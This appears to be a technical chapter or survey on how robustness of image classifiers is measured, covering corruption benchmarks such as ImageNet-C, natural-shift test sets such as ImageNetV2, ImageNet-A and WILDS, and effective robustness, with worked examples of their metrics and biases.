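| Group | Corruption | AlexNet's error (%) | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
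|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Noise | Shot | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Noise | Impulse | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Blur | Defocus | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Blur | Frosted glass | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
| Blur | Motion | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Blur | Zoom | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Weather | Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
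| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| Digital | JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

In the first row, a corruption error of 80 means that ResNet-50 mislabels about 0.80 × 88.6 = 70.9% of pictures with Gaussian noise. Its clean error is 23.9%, so noise raises its error by 47.0 percentage points. Noise raises AlexNet's error by 45.1 points, from 43.5% to 88.6%. The relative corruption error of 104 is 47.0/45.1 as a percentage.

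ResNet-50's 15 corruption errors average 76.87 (1,153 / 15), while the published mCE is 76.7. Rounding can explain the difference, because the table lists whole numbers. Each value can be off by up to half a point, and so can their average.

Averaging over many corruptions shows when a remedy helps with only one. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a denoising filter to each picture before passing it to ResNet-50. The mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise.

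### How the two scores can disagree

Suppose AlexNet mislabels 80% of images under every corruption, 36.5 points above its clean error of 43.5%. Classifier A mislabels 40% of clean images and 64% of corrupted ones, so its mCE is 64/80, or 80%, and its relative mCE is 24/36.5, or 66%. Classifier B mislabels 20% of clean images and 56% of corrupted ones, for an mCE of 70% and a relative mCE of 99%.

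B makes fewer mistakes than A on both clean and corrupted images, so almost anyone should prefer it, yet A has a much better relative score. A classifier that is always wrong would have a perfect relative mCE of 0, since corruption cannot make it worse. The relative score is useful for checking whether progress on corrupted images goes beyond progress on clean ones, but it is a poor way to choose a model.

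### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Hendrycks and Dietterich used both scores in 2019 to judge several years of progress in network design. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. They concluded that most of the improvement on corrupted images came from better overall accuracy and that robustness itself had barely changed.

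This conclusion depends on how one measures the loss. Multiplying ResNet-50's corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives ResNet-50 an average error of about 61% on ImageNet-C, compared with 79% for AlexNet. ResNet-50 therefore loses about 37 percentage points to corruption and AlexNet about 35, which fits the conclusion. But AlexNet keeps only 37% of its clean accuracy (21.1 of 56.5 points), while ResNet-50 keeps 51% (39 of 76.1). By that measure, which Laugros and colleagues used in their 2019 comparison with adversarial robustness, ResNet-50 is clearly more robust.

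Two corruptions also account for the entire apparent decline. AlexNet loses little accuracy to elastic transformation and JPEG compression, so a few extra points of loss give ResNet-50 relative errors of 146 and 132. Without these two, its relative mCE would be 99.8. The stagnation also did not extend to every newer design, since ResNeXt-50, a ResNet-50 variant with a clean error of 22.9%, had a relative mCE of 88.6.

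### ImageNet-P and flip probability

ImageNet-P, the companion benchmark of slowly changing image sequences, scores consistency. Each of its ten perturbations produces *m* sequences of *n* frames, and the flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted label changes:

$$\mathrm{FP}^{f}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_{j})\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

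Here $x^{(i)}_{j}$ is frame *j* of sequence *i*, and the bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree. If a network labels four frames "toucan", "toucan", "pelican" and "toucan", its label changes at two of three steps, so the flip probability is 67%. In noise sequences, each later frame has fresh noise, so the comparison is with the clean first frame instead of the previous one.

ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on sequences where the image gradually changes scale, so its prediction changed about once every six frames. The summary score, called the mean flip rate, is a model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's and averaged over the perturbations, as with corruption error. ResNet-50 has a mean flip rate of 58.0, so its predictions are much steadier than AlexNet's, even though its relative mCE is slightly worse.

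### Smaller pictures, stranger corruptions and three dimensions

CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruptions to the small photographs of CIFAR-10, so experiments need less compute, but the results may not carry over to larger images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, the first version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) reported that robustness on corrupted 32 by 32 pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

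ImageNet-C-bar tests whether progress on ImageNet-C extends to corruptions of other kinds. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, including checkerboards, concentric waves and sparkles, and looked for the ten least like the original 15. To compare them, they ran clean and corrupted pictures through a trained network and took the activity of its last hidden layer, a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$ for each picture *x*. They described a corruption *t* by the average change it causes:

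$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two corruptions are similar if they change these numbers in similar ways. Mintun and colleagues also matched the difficulty of the two benchmarks. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training mislabelled 58.1% of pictures on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C-bar, so if a method does worse on the new corruptions, the reason is probably not just that the pictures are harder. The similarity measure is imperfect. It led them to select a noise made of scattered dark pixels as very different from impulse noise, which scatters bright ones.

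Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, addressed a different weakness. ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat surface, so its fog ignores how far away things are. Their 20 corruptions mostly use the depth of the scene. For fog, they use the standard optical formula

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

where *R* is the clean picture, *A* the light of the fog itself, *d* the distance to the object at pixel *x* and *β* the thickness of the fog. With *β* = 0.05 per metre, 61% of the light from a car 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 5% of the light from a house 60 metres away. Other corruptions blur everything outside the focal distance, cast shadows or hide one object behind another. Where ImageNet-C has a counterpart, Kar and colleagues set each severity so that the pictures differed from the originals by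 the same average amount on a standard measure of image similarity.

ImageNet photographs have no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues used depth estimated by another network for the ImageNet version. On scenes with known depth, errors on images made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with errors on images made with true depth, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. They also compared their focus effects with ones made in Adobe After Effects, a professional graphics program, and found a correlation of 0.80. However, After Effects also only simulates focus, and both checks used a network that estimates surface orientation rather than a classifier.

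Corruptions such as noise and fog do not move objects, so the same method works for object detection, which draws a box around each object, and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. According to Agnihotri and colleagues, Michaelis and colleagues built corrupted versions of the datasets MS-COCO, PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes for such tasks. They judged the lowest of the five severities too weak and the highest too strong.

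### How well synthetic corruptions match real ones

ImageNet-C does not isolate its corruptions perfectly, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every image as a lightly compressed JPEG. An image with Gaussian noise, for example, also has some compression damage. Mintun and colleagues instead applied corruptions in memory, because compression can change results, especially for corruptions that affect fine detail.

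A bigger concern is whether success on artificial snow or blur carries over to real snow or blur. The evidence is most favourable for blur. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) compared results on ImageNet-C with results on 1,000 real blurry photographs, found on Flickr by searching for class names together with "blurry" (*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, 2021). Larger models, self-attention, diverse augmentation and pretraining all helped on both. This supports ImageNet-C as a guide to which methods help against blur, though blur is probably among the easier effects to imitate.

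For weather, Agnihotri and colleagues tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They compared each model's score on artificially corrupted Cityscapes pictures with its score on ACDC, a dataset of similar streets photographed at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The average score over all 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on ACDC. Individual corruptions varied widely:

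| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues call synthetic corruptions a reliable proxy on average, which seems too generous because they compared raw scores. A generally better segmentation model will tend to score higher on both synthetic and real images, even if synthetic weather has little in common with real weather. The low figure for fog matters more, because a researcher who used synthetic fog to pick a model for foggy roads could easily pick the wrong one.

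Cameras also alter images. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took about 202,000 photographs of them, with the lamps on or off and varying the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original pictures correctly but only 32.2% of the photographs taken with automatic exposure.

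Baek and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 further with different augmentations. Adding two strong methods, AugMix and DeepAugment, to basic colour changes raised accuracy on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%. On the new photographs, which contain real camera effects, accuracy fell from 50.4% to 49.1%.

Baek and colleagues acknowledge that photographs of a screen are not photographs of the objects themselves. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes a follow-up dataset for which Baek and other researchers instead photographed printed pictures under six kinds of lighting.

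### What the average gives weight to

The definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but the mCE weights all 15 equally. The weighting greatly affects the error rate a user can expect, since ResNet-50 mislabels about 32% of ImageNet-C's pictures with altered brightness but 77% of those with impulse noise. No single average can describe performance for both a security camera that faces changing daylight and a faulty sensor that produces stray pixels.

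Dividing by AlexNet's errors weights the corruptions unequally. One extra percentage point of error on brightness raises that corruption error by 1.8 points, while one extra point on impulse noise raises it by only 1.1, because AlexNet does much worse on noise. In the relative score, the increases are 7.7 and 2.0 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would do, even one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into a plain average error rate. Any baseline gives a usable score, but the choice can change how closely matched models rank.

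Weighting corruptions equally also counts some weaknesses several times. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, define two corruptions as overlapping if training on either one makes a network more robust to the other. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by how they overlap, then assembled thousands of random benchmarks from them. For each benchmark, they compared how much accuracy 21 models lost on it with how much the models lost on five test sets of natural distribution shift.

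Benchmarks with six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.67 with the natural test sets. Taking one corruption from each of the six categories raised this to 0.72, and taking three from each raised it to 0.75. The older benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, had average correlations of 0.70 and 0.65. Covering more categories, and covering them evenly, therefore helps, though not by much. On two of the five natural test sets, both older benchmarks had higher correlations than the new ones.

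*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared models' effective robustness to synthetic corruptions with their effective robustness to natural shifts. Effective robustness is the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's accuracy on unshifted data would predict, so a generally better model gains no advantage. Effective robustness to some synthetic corruptions was a better predictor of effective robustness to natural shifts than others, but none correlated highly with all of the natural shifts.

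Mintun and colleagues suggest that such studies disagree because robustness may carry over from a synthetic corruption to a real one only when the two affect a picture in similar ways, and different studies used different pairs. They did not test this on real corruptions, and the street-scene results fit it only partly. Synthetic frost, a translucent layer over the whole picture, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. But synthetic snow was the best match of all, although, as Agnihotri and colleagues note, it doesn't look much like real snow to a person.

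## Test sets of natural distribution shift

A benchmark such as ImageNet-C contains only the kinds of corruption that its designers programmed. Test sets of natural distribution shift use new, unedited pictures and vary the source, viewpoint, style of depiction, or the people and places shown. Their makers also selected images in very different ways, and the selection method alone can change the measured accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

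### ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original collection

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new ImageNet test set while changing as little as possible. They searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same years as ImageNet's and asked crowd workers to check them, with instructions that closely matched the originals. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and picked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The final set, ImageNetV2, has ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes.

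Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The top-5 accuracy of the best model of 2018 fell to roughly the level of five years earlier.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let *S* be the original test set and *D* the distribution behind it, *S′* and *D′* the new ones, and *E* a model's error rate on each. Then

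$$E_{S'}-E_{S}=\big(E_{S'}-E_{D'}\big)+\big(E_{D'}-E_{D}\big)+\big(E_{D}-E_{S}\big)$$

The first bracket is random sampling error, which is about one percentage point in either direction for 10,000 images. The last is overfitting to the test set, a concern because researchers had tuned their models on the same ImageNet images for years. If overfitting caused the drop, more recent models, which have had more of this tuning, should lose more accuracy on new images, but they lost slightly less. This comparison would not detect overfitting that affected every model equally. The middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions, is therefore the most likely cause.

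Recht and colleagues then built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, changing only the rule for choosing among them:

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match ImageNet's selection frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

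Recht et al. removed mislabelled images from all three ImageNetV2 test sets, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points between the sets, about as much as it varies among the convolutional networks developed since AlexNet. They measured an average selection frequency of 0.71 for ImageNet, so the first sampling rule, which matched ImageNet's selection frequencies, seemed the fairest comparison. The 11.8-point drop on that set became their main result.

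### The dispute over how the pictures were matched

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the match was biased. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a picture. These estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, but their errors still skew the match because ImageNet's pictures had already passed a quality check and the Flickr pool had not.

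Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, clear ones that 90% of workers select and confusing ones that 60% select. ImageNet is 90% clear pictures and the Flickr pool only 30%. If ten workers see each picture, a clear one gets exactly eight votes 19% of the time and a confusing one 12% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a picture with eight votes has a 94% probability of being clear if it comes from ImageNet, but only 41% if it comes from the Flickr pool. The expected true selection frequencies of the two pictures are 88% and 72%, although both have a measured frequency of 80%.

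Engstrom and colleagues derive the general effect in a simple model. If the true frequencies follow a beta distribution with parameters *α* and *β* on Flickr, and with *α* + 1 and *β* in ImageNet, then matching with *n* workers per picture produces a new test set with the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

where *s* is the true selection frequency. With *α* = *β* = 2 and ten workers, the new set is 71% ImageNet-like and 29% raw Flickr. More workers shrink the Flickr part, but no finite number removes it.

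Engstrom and colleagues tested this on the real pictures by showing each one to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so ImageNetV2's pictures were harder to identify after all. Both numbers are higher than before, probably because the new workers were screened, so they also went back to the original votes. When they matched pictures using votes from only five of the original workers instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noisy votes cause it.

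They then estimated what accuracy would be if ImageNetV2 had ImageNet's true frequencies. Reweighting the pictures by the new votes cut the gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Forty votes are still noisy, so this leaves some bias. A standard statistical correction reduced the gap to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the noise put it at 3.6, with an uncertainty of 1.5. On that last estimate, the flawed match explains about 8 of the 11.7 points. The exact figure depends on the assumed shape of the distributions, but reweighting alone removes half the gap.

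Some of the remaining accuracy gap may also come from selection. ImageNet's images were approved by the original workers and, years later, by the new ones, while ImageNetV2's images needed approval only from the new workers. Engstrom and colleagues could not correct for this difference.

The two groups partly agree. Recht and colleagues also attributed the drop in accuracy to slightly harder pictures, and both groups found that classifiers do worse on pictures that fewer people select. The correction does undermine the idea that a model loses 12 percentage points of accuracy on a faithful repeat of ImageNet. Users whose photographs are a little less clear than ImageNet's should still expect some loss.

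### ImageNet-A and the filter against ResNet-50

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) explicitly selected hard pictures. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that a competent classifier should not confuse, then downloaded pictures from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings.

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the pictures with two versions of ResNet-50. Each network classified ten crops of every picture, and the researchers deleted the picture if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. To keep one common mistake from dominating, they limited each confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled "lynx", to 15 pictures. Finally, they picked clear pictures of a single class by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, the filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and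 the final selection left 80.

The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch and not used in the filtering classified 2.2% of them correctly. Typical networks score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated their own students' accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%.

The ImageNet-A filter threw out 89% of the dragonfly pictures because at least one of the networks had recognised them or come fairly close. ResNet-50's 98% error rate on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't apply to real photographs in general. The test set measures how badly a model does on its hardest natural pictures, but not how common those pictures are.

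Filtering against one model also makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose models A and B each mislabel 100 of the same 1,000 pictures, and 60 of these errors are shared. On a test set of A's 100 errors, A scores 0% and B scores 40%. If the test set were B's 100 errors instead, the scores would be reversed, although the two models are equally accurate on the full 1,000 pictures. A model that scores higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A may therefore be better, or may just make different mistakes.

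Early results on ImageNet-A suggest that different networks shared many of the same mistakes. AlexNet, which is older, weaker and quite different in design, scored 1.8%, and a convolutional network called DenseNet-121 scored about 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. One network labelled a swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the video frame. The errors were not a single quirk that a little more training could fix, since a ResNet-50 trained further on 80% of ImageNet-A still classified less than 2% of the remaining images correctly.

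### ObjectNet and control over the scene

Photographs posted online tend to show objects from the usual side and in the usual place, so a model can, for example, recognise a frying pan partly from the stove under it. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues removed such hints by commissioning photographs with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), crowd workers used a mobile app to take the 50,000 pictures, which show 313 kinds of everyday object. Barbu and colleagues reported that recognition models did 40% to 45% worse on these pictures than on other benchmarks.

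Random viewpoints may not explain the whole drop. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) gave the models only the object rather than the whole scene. This improved their performance by 20% to 30% and recovered about 10% to 15% of the loss relative to the figures Barbu and colleagues published. So clutter and the object's position in the frame contributed to the drop. Borji also found that many ObjectNet pictures are hard for people, and that people and models tend to struggle with the same ones. Even so, he concluded that most of the models' weakness was real.

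### Renditions, sketches and new populations

ImageNet's workers were instructed to avoid drawings and paintings, and two test sets consist of the kinds of images this excluded. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, including paintings, cartoons, origami, toys and sculptures. A standard ResNet-50 labels about 36% of them correctly, compared with about 92% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. ImageNet-Sketch has 50 mostly black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 classes, collected through image searches for sketches. ResNet-50 labels about a quarter of them correctly.

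WILDS, a collection of datasets released in 2021, is closer to the problems users of these systems face. It supplies both training and test data and reserves whole groups, such as a hospital or a set of cameras, for testing. In one task, a model looks for tumours in microscope images of tissue. Its accuracy was about 93% on images from the hospitals it had trained on and about 70% on images from a new hospital, where staining and equipment differ. In another, models are tested on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in new places. In a third, models identify what a satellite image shows, such as a school or a farm, and are tested on images from later years. Accuracy on those later images was about 53% overall but only about 32% in Africa, the worst region.

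### A century of school portraits

A more recent comparison, *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026), follows a single population through time, using 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The task is to tell male from female students, so random guessing is about 50% accurate. Hairstyles, clothes and image quality changed over the century, but poses stayed nearly the same.

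Holzinger and Colletti split the portraits into 104 yearly groups. For each year *i*, they trained a model on the portraits up to and including that year, then tested it on every year *j*. For years it had trained on, they used the 30% of portraits they had held back. With *M*ᵢⱼ as the accuracy of the model trained up to year *i* on portraits from year *j*, the decline is

$$\text{decay}=\operatorname{mean}_{i}\,M_{ii}-\operatorname{mean}_{j>i}\,M_{ij}$$

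They did this for 21 models, with five training runs each. Twelve learned from the portraits alone, and the other nine combined a fixed, pretrained network with a small trainable classifier. All 21 lost accuracy on future portraits, by 7.1 to 13.9 percentage points. Convolutional networks were among those that lost the most. The accuracy of the model that did best on future portraits fell from 92.7% to 79.0%.

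The yearly results show a less steady decline than these averages suggest. Models trained up to 1944 lost between 12 and 21 points, depending on the type of network. But when trained up to 1978, all five types did 1 to 6 points better on later portraits than on those from 1978, so time alone evidently doesn't determine how hard a new picture is. Perhaps men's and women's hairstyles were unusually alike in the late 1970s, though Holzinger and Colletti did not test this.

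The formula also gives early models a large weight. The model trained only on pictures from 1905 contributes 103 future scores, nearly all close to chance, while the one trained on pictures up to 2012 contributes only one. The reported decline is therefore partly due to very little training data in the early years, and a company that retrains its model on decades of pictures might see a much smaller decline.

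### Why one average can mislead

| Test set | What shifts | How its makers chose the pictures | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Image source, slightly | Matched ImageNet's selection frequencies | 11 to 14 points lower |
| ObjectNet | Viewpoint, rotation, background | Commissioned new photographs | 40% to 45% lower |
| ImageNet-A | Unusual scenes | Deleted what two ResNet-50s recognised | ResNet-50: 2.2% |
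| ImageNet-R | Style | Collected art, toys and other renditions | ResNet-50: about 36% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Style | Searched for sketches | ResNet-50: about 24% |
| WILDS | Hospital, camera, region, time | Held back whole groups | Tumour task: 93% to 70% |
| School portraits | Time | Tested on years after training | 7.1 to 13.9 points lower |

Newer models have surpassed the early results on the ImageNet-based sets. DINOv3, a large vision model that Meta released in 2025, scores about 88% on ImageNet itself with a simple classifier on top. It scores roughly 81% on ImageNetV2, 79% on ObjectNet, 87% on ImageNet-A, 91% on ImageNet-R and 71% on ImageNet-Sketch. Its training images came from the web, so some of these test sets may not be outside its training distribution.

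The order of difficulty has also changed. ImageNet-A was by far the hardest set for ResNet-50, but DINOv3 does better on it than on ImageNetV2, which was meant to be no harder than ImageNet. This is partly because ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, while ImageNetV2 has 1,000. ImageNet-A's extreme difficulty was also relative to the ResNet-50s used to select its images.

Researchers often summarise robustness as the average over several of these sets, so such peculiarities affect the average. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a vision transformer called DeiT-base scored 28.2% on ImageNet-A, 26 points more than ResNet-50. That difference would put the transformer's average over the five ImageNet-based sets 5.2 points above ResNet-50's, even if the two models scored the same on the other four. Replacing ImageNetV2 with Recht and colleagues' easier set, the one with a minimum frequency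 of 0.7, would raise a typical model's average by 1.7 points.

Giving the five test sets equal weight is as arbitrary as giving the corruptions equal weight in the mCE. Style accounts for two fifths of the average because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both test it, and none of the five sets contains images like those from a hospital's microscopes.

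## Whether accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy under shift

A model that is more accurate than another on ordinary ImageNet photographs is usually more accurate on ImageNetV2 too. When a new training method raises accuracy on a shifted test set, it may have made the model more robust to the shift or just more accurate overall. Researchers compare each model with many others to tell which happened.

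### Plotting one accuracy against the other

The comparison uses a scatter plot in which each point is one trained model, with in-distribution (ID) accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted test set on the vertical axis. A model that lost no accuracy under shift would lie on the diagonal. Nearly all models lie below the diagonal, but on many shifted test sets they fall close to a single line, so a model's ID accuracy predicts its accuracy under shift.

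Percentages are an awkward scale for this plot. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of all errors, yet both steps have the same length. Researchers therefore stretch both axes with one of two functions:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \operatorname{probit}(p)=\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here *p* is the accuracy and Φ is the same Gaussian function as in the formula for errors in noise. The logit and probit are both 0 at 50% accuracy and grow without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. On the logit scale, 90% is 2.2 and 99% is 4.6.

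*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the scales using R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy explained by a straight line. On ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, a repeat collection of CIFAR-10, R² was 0.98 with plain percentages and 1.0 with either stretched scale, so stretching only straightens a relationship that is already nearly linear.

### Effective and relative robustness

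Taori, Dave and colleagues defined two measures based on this plot in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Let acc₁(*f*) be the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test set and acc₂(*f*) its accuracy on the shifted one. Let *β*(*x*) be the shifted accuracy that the fitted line predicts for a model with standard accuracy *x*. The effective robustness of *f* is

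$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

If *f′* is a version of *f* with some added method, such as a new augmentation, its relative robustness is

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose that, for some test set, the line halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 75% standard accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. (On the logit scale, this line has a slope of 1 and lies ln 2 below the diagonal.) An ordinary model scores exactly 75% and 60%, and its makers try three changes:

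| Model | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Line predicts | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 60% | 60% | 0 | – |
| Larger network | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | +6.7 |
| New augmentation | 75% | 64% | 60% | +4 | +4 |
| Training on blurred pictures only | 60% | 50% | 42.9% | +7.1 | −10 |

The larger network gains 6.7 points on the shifted images but no effective robustness, because any ordinary model with 80% standard accuracy would score as high on them. A user would still prefer the larger network to the original, and even to the model with the new augmentation. The model trained on blurred pictures has the highest effective robustness but the worst accuracy on both test sets.

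In a study by Taori and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained on defocus blur had an ImageNet accuracy of 31.9%, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.3 points, higher than that of some of the best models. The researchers therefore require a useful method to improve both effective robustness and accuracy under shift.

### Whether gains on corruptions carry over

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which included corruptions, restyled pictures, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts. They fitted lines relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy under shift, using 78 standard models that were trained only on the usual ImageNet images and used no method aimed at robustness. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 (R² of 1.00) and close for ObjectNet (0.95). Most models that did use such a method also lay near these lines.

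For the models outside the baseline group, the study then correlated effective robustness to corruptions, averaged over all types, with effective robustness to each natural shift:

| Natural test set | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 0.60 |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 0.50 |

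Training that makes a model much more accurate on corrupted images can do little for its robustness on new photographs. A ResNet-50 trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On the new photographs in ImageNetV2, its effective robustness was only 0.7 points higher (−0.1 compared with −0.8).

The video frames in YTBB-Robust are an exception. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed pictures raised its accuracy on these frames by 6.3 points and gave it an effective robustness of 5.4. The same model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.2. Video frames are often compressed and blurred, so the gain fits Mintun and colleagues' suggestion that robustness carries over between similar changes.

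Adversarial training also improved effective robustness in a stricter version of the video tests, where a model had to classify a frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. But the ResNet-50s among them were usually less accurate on these tests than the ordinary ResNet-50, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points respectively.

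Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and the best of several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, trained with Google's collection of 300 million images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy, while the line predicted a loss of 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.2, so the size of the dataset alone evidently doesn't explain the gains.

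Taori and colleagues also trained models on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet images. The smaller training sets lowered both accuracies but left the models on the line. Removing classes had the same result. Because all these training sets were smaller than ImageNet, and the random subsets had the same mix of pictures, the experiments don't show whether a larger or more varied collection would move a model off the line.

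The slope relating ImageNet-A accuracy to ImageNet accuracy changes at the level of ResNet-50. Less accurate models score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The slope changes there because the filter used to build ImageNet-A removed the pictures that ResNet-50 recognised. A gain of 20 points on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect an improvement of only two or three points on ImageNet.

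### Where the line holds and where it fails

Miller and colleagues extended the search to other datasets, using more than 3,000 trained models. Some of these models used older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours (which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures).

| Training images | Shifted test images | R² on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Repeat collection (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 |
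| CIFAR-10 | Shrunken ImageNet pictures (CINIC-10) | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Tumour images | New hospital | 0.40 |

In detailed tests on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, changing the network's size, the length of training or the number of training images moved a model along the line but not off it. Models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but followed a different line for the wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's more varied camera angles helped on the wildlife images, though they did not test this.

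In the tumour task, Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not help. This may be partly because the test images are small patches from only ten microscope slides, so they contain few independent cases. To test whether this could matter, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR test sets from many altered copies of a few pictures. R² fell from 0.94 with many distinct pictures to 0.66 with very few.

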